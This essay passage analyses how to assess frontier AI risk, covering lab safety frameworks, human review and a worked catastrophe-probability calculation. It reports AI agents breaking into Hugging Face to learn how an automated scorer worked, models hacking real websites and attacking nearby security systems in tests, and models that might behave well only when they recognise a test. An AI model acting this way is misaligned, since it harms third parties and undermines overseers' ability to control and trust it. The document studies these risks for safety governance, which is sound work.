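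But the chemist's advantage comes from choosing tests, and a system can choose tests without running them. Scientist AI is meant to recommend experiments in this way. A person would have to carry out each experiment, so learning would be slower than if a robot did it, and the second objection would partly repeat the first.

Much of what Gwern counts as action also takes place inside the computer. One of his examples is attention, a technique that lets a neural network focus on the most relevant parts of its input. Chat assistants built on language models use it and still only answer questions. Choosing which words in a document to focus on is much less dangerous than choosing which company's servers to search. His argument shows that a useful system has to make choices, but many of them don't require access to the outside world.

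The conflict between safety and usefulness is strongest when a system needs information that is out of its reach. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so largely to find out how an automated scorer worked. Agents that could only reason about the scorer would have been safer, but they would have learned less. For work of this kind, a developer can't remove the danger without giving up some usefulness.

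### Which forecast came true

In 2012, Karnofsky thought people should picture general AI as a tool by default. For some years he looked right. The first general systems that many people used were chat assistants, which answered a message and then waited for the next one. They had also got most of their ability from predicting text, without needing to act in the world, which fits his view better than Gwern's.

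Then developers connected the same models to tools. Mitchell and colleagues say the marketing of AI agents as the next big advance began at the end of 2024. By 2026 coding agents were in wide use, and experienced users of Claude Code often let it approve its own actions. Customers wanted the work done and many stopped checking each step, so the commercial half of Gwern's forecast has held up well.

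Gwern's claim about intelligence is harder to judge, since a chat assistant and an agent may run on the same model. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, is now a standard part of training leading models, as he would have expected. But he had described it as a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, and developers instead trained models on text first, then rewarded them for results. He has since written that he thought the danger of a tool behaving like an agent was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents after learning only from text.

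Drexler was also partly right. Companies sell agents for particular jobs, such as programming or customer service, and no single agent runs everything. But many of these products are the same few general models with different instructions, whereas he pictured services that each have limited abilities.

None of this shows that people will always prefer agents. Developers released agents before anyone had seen one attack another company, and buyers may be more careful now. The forecasts are also about what people would choose freely, and laws can limit their choices.

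### What could keep people reviewing

A law could require review from every company, so that none lost customers to a rival that skipped it. In the example above, all of them would have to settle for the fourfold gain. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, but he expects the pressure to remain. It would be hardest to resist where rivals are outside the law's reach, as in war. He points out that the US military repeatedly promised to keep people in control of its drones, while operational pressures led those people to approve decisions without real review. A law can require a person's approval, but making sure that the person thinks about the decision first is much harder.

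Regulators would also have to decide which systems need review. According to *Mind The Gap* (2026), the European Union's AI Act, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, and Singapore's framework all treat autonomy as a matter of degree. *Mind The Gap* argues that this is a mistake because agents differ in structure from earlier software. In practice, a sliding scale also lets a company argue that its product falls just below the threshold for review. Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at running code beyond set limits. That line is easier to state, but an inspector would have to test the limits to know which side a product was on.

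Making companies pay for the harm their systems do would give them a reason to review the systems' work without telling them how. Suppose reviewing a task takes ten minutes and costs £10, one task in 100 contains a serious error, and the reviewer catches 80% of these errors. Review then prevents 0.008 errors per task, so it pays for itself if an average error does more than £1,250 of damage. But if the company pays for only a tenth of the damage and others bear the rest, review saves the company money only when an average error does more than £12,500 of damage.

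Liability is weakest for the largest harms. A company worth £1 billion can't pay for £100 billion of damage, so the damage beyond the first billion gives it no extra financial reason to be careful. It may also go bankrupt long before a court reaches a decision. For catastrophic risk, a government would probably have to require insurance or safeguards in advance.

Some buyers will pay for review even if no law requires it. Drexler argues that human oversight can add value, and that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. This is plausible for decisions that are rare and expensive. If planning a factory takes 1,000 hours of machine work and 10 hours of review, dropping the review saves only about 1% of the time. But the calculation that worries Gwern applies here too. If the machine work becomes 100 times faster, it takes 10 hours, and dropping the review halves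 the total time.

Buyers are most likely to keep reviewing work when checking it is quick compared with doing it. For example, a computer can check a mathematical proof written in a suitable language, and an accountant can compare a total with a bank statement. In the hour-long task, cutting the review from ten minutes to one would allow a tenfold gain with every result still checked. Developers can encourage review by making a system's work easy to check, for example by having an agent list, before it starts, every outside computer it intends to contact. An assessor can ask reviewers how long each check takes now and what they would stop checking if the work arrived ten times faster.

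## Combining the findings into one decision

By this stage an assessor may have an uplift ratio, a rate of misbehaviour in tests, a list of the people who can give the system orders, and a guess at how long its reviewers will keep reading. The assessor can't add these up because they are in different units, but someone still has to decide whether to release the system, to whom, and with what access.

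### How current rules divide the risks

The companies that make the leading models rate several dangers separately, and their lists have changed. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, OpenAI (2023) tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and "model autonomy". In April 2025 it replaced model autonomy with self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, and made long-range autonomy a research category, for possible dangers it was still studying. It also dropped persuasion from the list. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would handle persuasion through its terms of service and by watching how people used its models.

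OpenAI's 2026 governance framework includes autonomous action in its tiers for particular dangers. The top tier for cyberattacks covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention". A model reaches the top tier for weapons if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and produce a biological threat with no person involved. An assessor needs to know which of these applies, because the first requires checks on the model's users and the second requires limits on the equipment it can control. OpenAI also has tiers for loss of control, based on how well a model works alone and evades detection, but it calls most of them exploratory.

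Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four thresholds, each for a different danger:

- The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapon and use them.
- It replaces the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, one that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more.
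- It could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research.
- People rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is good enough at pursuing goals and hiding its actions that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

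The sabotage threshold depends on both what a model can do and where people use it, so a company could bring a model back below that threshold by taking away its access. That would not bring it below the weapons thresholds, because a person who wants a weapon needs only the model's answers.

None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this odd, but accepts that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own. The omission makes Anthropic's ratings hard to compare with OpenAI's, because a skill that puts a model in OpenAI's highest category may not meet any of Anthropic's thresholds.

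Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) sets levels for misuse (weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and for automated AI research. Its exploratory approach to misalignment looks for models that reason well enough to undermine human control. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control as risks, and lists a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances among the sources of those risks. A developer that follows the code therefore has to consider more than what its model can do.

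The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft of an American bill, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Under such a rule, Hugging Face could presumably have claimed damages from OpenAI for the July intrusion without showing that anybody intended it. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

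| Rule | Misuse | The system's own conduct | A harmful lawful director |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tiers for cyberattacks and weapons; manipulation under study | Tiers for loss of control | No separate category |
| Anthropic | Two weapons thresholds | A threshold for sabotage | Partly, under automated research |
| Google DeepMind | Levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Exploratory | No separate category |
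| EU code | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Loss of control | No separate category |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Liability for unintended actions | No liability rule aimed at it |

The last column is the weakest. Anthropic comes closest to filling it by recommending that companies restrict what their own staff, including the chief executive, can do with a model that automates research. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone. An assessor who used only these rules could miss the danger of a coup.

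### One skill, two dangers

Astra, an OpenAI model, shows how a single skill can raise the risks of misuse and loss of control together. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model at the High level before releasing it. At the Critical level, the company must also do so during development, whether or not it plans a release, so the possibility alone affected how OpenAI could train Astra.

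OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company cited both the Hugging Face intrusion and the evidence about Astra, so the slowdown doesn't show what effect a high capability score would have had by itself. The new monitoring was using roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

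On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model to get that rating. The company said it had to guard against malicious people using the model and against the model taking unauthorised actions without a malicious user, and it tested the two separately. When people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting target nearby, to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

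Astra was more capable than its predecessor and, in these tests, less inclined to overstep, which is evidence against the idea that capability and bad conduct must rise together. Astra might still behave worse elsewhere, since a model that recognised a test as a trap might avoid overstepping only in that test.

The refusal result is less reassuring because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have an 83% chance of tricking Astra at least once and an almost 100% chance of tricking GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does have other safeguards, including classifiers and stricter treatment of accounts that look risky.

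OpenAI decided to release Astra but to limit who could use its most advanced cyber skills, starting with a small group of testers and then extending access to people doing defensive work. The same model can be acceptable for one group of users and unacceptable for another, so an assessor should judge each planned use as well as the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, likewise separates research, where the company relies on containment, from internal use and public release.

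### Why Anthropic's rating rose

Anthropic published a Risk Report on 14 August 2026 that rates each of four threats. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, points to two ratings that had worsened, though neither was above "low".

One of these was the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings. In an April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic thought its detailed argument probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain, not because it had found a particular way its models were likely to cause a disaster.

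That was a good reason to raise the rating. Much of Anthropic's argument has the form "if our models were seriously misaligned, we would have noticed". But in one of its evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic discovered this only when it searched its records after the events at OpenAI. Having overlooked this for so long, Anthropic should be less confident that it would have noticed other problems.

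The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also went up, and Anthropic applied the change retroactively. The company has filters that block dangerous biological answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on some contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. The traffic came from about 50,000 people and was labelled as internal use. Testing how well the filters recognised dangerous requests would not have revealed the problem, because the filters were off for that traffic. An estimate of how likely a safeguard is to fail therefore has to account for the chance that it isn't running.

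Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low". It was less confident in this rating than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, which staff use heavily for coding and other work. Keeping a model inside the company removes most of the risk that outsiders will misuse it, but does much less to reduce the risk from the model's own conduct. Internal use may even put the model where sabotage would matter most, since it can help build and test its successors.

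### A calculation with three paths

An assessor can't tell from separate ratings which danger deserves attention first, or how much a safeguard is worth. Suppose the assessor instead estimates the chance that a system will contribute to a catastrophe in the next year through misuse, its own conduct, or harmful direction by someone lawfully in charge of it. For each path, the assessor multiplies the chances of all the events needed for the system to contribute to a catastrophe.

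| Path | What has to happen | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Somebody makes a serious attempt (0.1) × safeguards fail (0.2) × the system makes the difference (0.05) | 0.001 |
| Own conduct | The system is able (0.2) × it is inclined (0.01) × it has access (0.5) × nobody stops it (0.2) | 0.0002 |
| Harmful lawful director | The director gives the order (0.01) × the system complies (0.5) × other checks fail (0.1) | 0.0005 |
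| Total | | 0.0017 |

The total is about one in 590 a year, or 1.7% over ten years if nothing changes. Adding the three probabilities double-counts years with two catastrophes, but such years are so unlikely here that it makes no practical difference. The assessor should add the probabilities rather than average them, because any one path is enough to cause a catastrophe. Averaging would give 0.0006 a year, and an extra path with a below-average probability would lower that figure even though it raises the risk.

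The next table shows how the total responds when some of the numbers change.

| Version | Misuse | Own conduct | Director | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0017 |
| Access cut from 0.5 to 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| Inclination 0.2 instead of 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.0055 |
| Inclination 0.2, with access cut to 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.0019 |
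| More capable system | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.0029 |

Cutting the system's access by 90% lowers the original total by only about 11%, because most of the risk comes from people. Halving the chance that the misuse safeguards fail would lower it by 29%. But if the chance that the system is inclined to cause harm is 0.2, the same cut in access lowers the total by about 65%. So an engineer who calls for tighter limits on access and a security officer who calls for better checks on users may agree about everything except how likely the system is to be inclined to cause harm.

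The last row doubles the chance that the system's help is decisive for an attacker and the chance that the system is able to cause a catastrophe itself. The total rises by about 70%, although nobody has become more malicious and the system has no more access than before. Capability affects two paths to catastrophe, while access and inclination affect only one. The case for judging usefulness separately from danger is weakest here, since general improvements that customers want would probably raise both probabilities.

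In this example, a developer could bring the own-conduct path back to 0.0002 by making the more capable system half as inclined to cause harm. The misuse path would still be twice as dangerous as before and would need its own remedy.

Inclination is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against outsiders in 9 of its 43 runs in AISI's test. In the 141,006 cases of unintended internet access, Anthropic's review found three incidents in which Claude hacked real websites, or about one in 47,000. The first rate is nearly 10,000 times the second. The models and tasks differed, and many of the 141,006 runs may have given Claude no reason to attack anything. Neither figure is a rate of attempted catastrophe, so neither can be used directly in the calculation. But if two measurements of fairly minor misconduct can differ this much, an assessor has little basis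 for choosing 0.01 over 0.2 and should do the calculation with both.

### When one failure makes another more likely

Multiplying the chances of each step in a path is correct only if people estimate each chance assuming the earlier steps have already happened. People often estimate each one separately, which can make the answer far too low.

In the own-conduct path, 0.2 might be the right estimate of how often people would fail to stop a system in general. Suppose, though, that they would fail 80% of the time against a system able to cause a catastrophe, and 5% of the time against any other. With a 20% chance that the system is able, the average is still

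0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2.

But the path concerns only the able system, so the last number should be 0.8. The chance of catastrophe by this path is then 0.0008, four times the original estimate.

Similar links exist in the other paths. More people will seriously attempt misuse if they hear that the safeguards fail. A leader willing to give a disastrous order may already have replaced the officials who were supposed to refuse it. Some failures also affect more than one path, such as broken logs that hide both a criminal customer and a misbehaving agent.

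Anthropic's Risk Report contains a calculation of this kind for new biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic puts the chance that any one dangerous group or government tries to develop such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5% to 20% per decade. Its overall estimates run from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, which is what these ranges would produce for ten such groups. The three ranges span factors of 10, 10 and 4, so the overall estimate varies by a factor of 400.

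Mowshowitz objects that governments would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed. If AI raised the chance of success from 1% to 10%, and this raised the chance of an attempt from 1% to 10% too, the risk would increase a hundredfold instead of tenfold. He also thinks the estimate for use is far too low, especially for accidents. He distrusts arguments that an event is unlikely because several unlikely things must happen first. This distrust is reasonable, since an author can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and leaving out the other ways it could happen.

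Anthropic's argument about misalignment has the same weakness, as the company recognises. It depends heavily on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight. If that claim is wrong, many of the others fail too, because seeing no misconduct would no longer be good evidence that there was none. Eight reasons for confidence give much less than eight times the protection of one if several depend on the same assumption.

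The arithmetic is still useful. It is most useful for finding the number on which a decision depends and for comparing safeguards, and least useful as a forecast. I would not trust anyone who reported a total of 0.0017 without also explaining what would raise it to 0.0055.

### Limits that ignore usefulness

Suppose an assessor has a range for the risk. It remains to decide whether the system's benefits should affect what happens next.

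Under a fixed limit, a model's benefits don't change how much risk is acceptable. In its governance framework, OpenAI requires safeguards to bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level before it deploys a model. A model that could find a cure for cancer would have to meet the same standard as one that improved advertising.

The main argument for setting a limit in advance is that whoever weighs the benefits usually has a stake in them. A company can see its revenue and its grateful customers, while the catastrophe is hypothetical and would mostly hurt other people, who never agreed to the risk. A limit set in advance also makes it easier for outsiders to notice when a company breaks its word. And extinction is irreversible, whereas a company can make up for a disappointing product later.

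Mowshowitz wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because "that is what commitments are for". He would allow changes on good evidence, but sets a higher bar when a company proposes one as a release approaches. He expects companies under that pressure to find reasons the rule doesn't apply.

A fixed limit works only if people can tell when a model has reached it. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it dropped its system of preset levels in February. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results were. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but found it hard to persuade others to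 act on such uncertain evidence.

The limit may also be vague. OpenAI's rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 version doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". If nobody has defined "sufficiently", a company can let a model's usefulness influence its decision without mentioning usefulness.

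Developers can also change fixed limits. Fortune reported that OpenAI had once promised to release nothing above "medium" risk. In 2025 the company said it would release "high" risk models with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released something similar.

### Asking whether the benefits are worth it

Anthropic's current policy requires a "risk-benefit determination", in which the company explains whether the benefits justify the risks it has identified, and why. The case for weighing benefits against risks is that refusing to deploy a system also has consequences. If Astra can find flaws in hospital software before criminals do, keeping it from defenders leaves those flaws in place for longer.

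Weighing benefits against risk can also be stricter than setting a fixed limit on risk. Under a limit of one in 5,000, a company could release a system with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, even if its only benefit was slightly better advertisements. The company would struggle to justify that release if it had to show that the benefit outweighed the risk.

The benefit of full access should be measured against the next best version of the system, not against having no system. Suppose a catastrophe in the three-path example would kill a million people. With full access, the system saves 5,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research. With access cut to 0.05, it saves 4,500. Full access therefore saves only 500 more lives a year than the safer version.

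If the chance of harmful inclination is 0.01, full access adds 0.00018 to the yearly risk, or 180 expected deaths, and is worth having on these figures. If the chance is 0.2, full access adds 0.0036, or 3,600 expected deaths, and the safer version is much better. Full access stops being worth the risk when the chance passes about 0.028. An assessor who can't say whether the chance is above or below that has not established that full access is worth the risk, however many lives the system saves.

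A fixed limit of one in 500 a year would also allow full access in the first case and forbid it in the second. A limit of one in 1,000 would forbid every version in the table, including those that save thousands of lives. So a fixed limit doesn't avoid the difficulty of estimating inclination, and somebody still has to choose the limit.

Expected deaths are a poor measure when the possible harm includes the permanent loss of human control or the end of civilisation. People would have no chance to correct the mistake, and no obvious number of lives saved this year would compensate for that. I therefore think the best rule combines the two approaches. A fixed limit should rule out any system whose risk is too high, whatever its benefits. Below that limit, the developer should still have to show that the benefits justify the risk and that no safer version would provide most of them.

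Competition makes even this hard to maintain. Anthropic used to promise to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It dropped the promise because careless companies would set the pace if careful ones paused. The problem is real, but every company can make the same argument. Suppose each of five companies adds about 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would only reduce the total from about 5% to about 4%, but if all five reason this way, the total stays at about 5%.

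The policy puts some limits on the argument. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about those rivals and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has a model that crosses its automated research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, though a company in a close race would rarely have such evidence. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

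### Signs that a judgement has gone wrong

An outsider can rarely repeat a company's risk assessment, but can look for signs that the company wanted a particular answer.

One sign is that a threshold moves as a model approaches it. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and its threshold for new weapons in May. Its stated reasons are plausible, and never correcting a badly worded rule would be worse. But Mowshowitz worries that the revised weapons threshold covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, and leaves out other ways it could help. An assessor can check whether the old wording would have given a different result for the company's latest model. If so, the company should explain why it is changing the rule now.

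A conclusion can also be more confident than its evidence allows. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the outside evaluator METR, found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. Readers should not have relied on that conclusion, although the finding doesn't show that the risk was high. The August rating of "low" needs similar caution, because by then Anthropic's most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements in its models.

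Mowshowitz summarises the benefits that Anthropic lists in its August report: its safeguards, its publication of safety information, its support for some regulation and the example it sets for other companies. He grants these some merit, but notes that the company can't be objective about them. Most are also benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier, so they would count equally in favour of almost any model it might build and can't help anyone choose between releasing a model now, releasing it with less access or waiting six months. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded its AI development still passed a cost-benefit test, but said this could change.

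It also matters who can refuse approval. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision. The policy requires outside review only when the Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust had not asked for a review of the August report. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing embarrassing failures that few outsiders could have discovered, but the same people built the models, assessed them and approved the result.

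The speed of OpenAI's decision is harder to interpret. The company took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to announcing that its safeguards were good enough for release. It had delayed expensive training and rebuilt much of its security, which is evidence that its rules had some effect on what it did. It may also have done most of the necessary work before 7 August. But a company that always finds its safeguards sufficient shortly before it wants to release something is probably not learning much from the assessment.

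The most useful precaution is to write down beforehand what would change the decision. OpenAI's framework partly requires this, as the company must record foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. For the system in the three-path example, the developer might write that it will cut access if tests put the chance of harmful inclination above 0.028, and withdraw the system if the total passes the fixed limit. It should also record who will check and when. If the developer can't think of any result that would lead it to hold the system back, it has already decided, and the assessment only serves to justify that decision.
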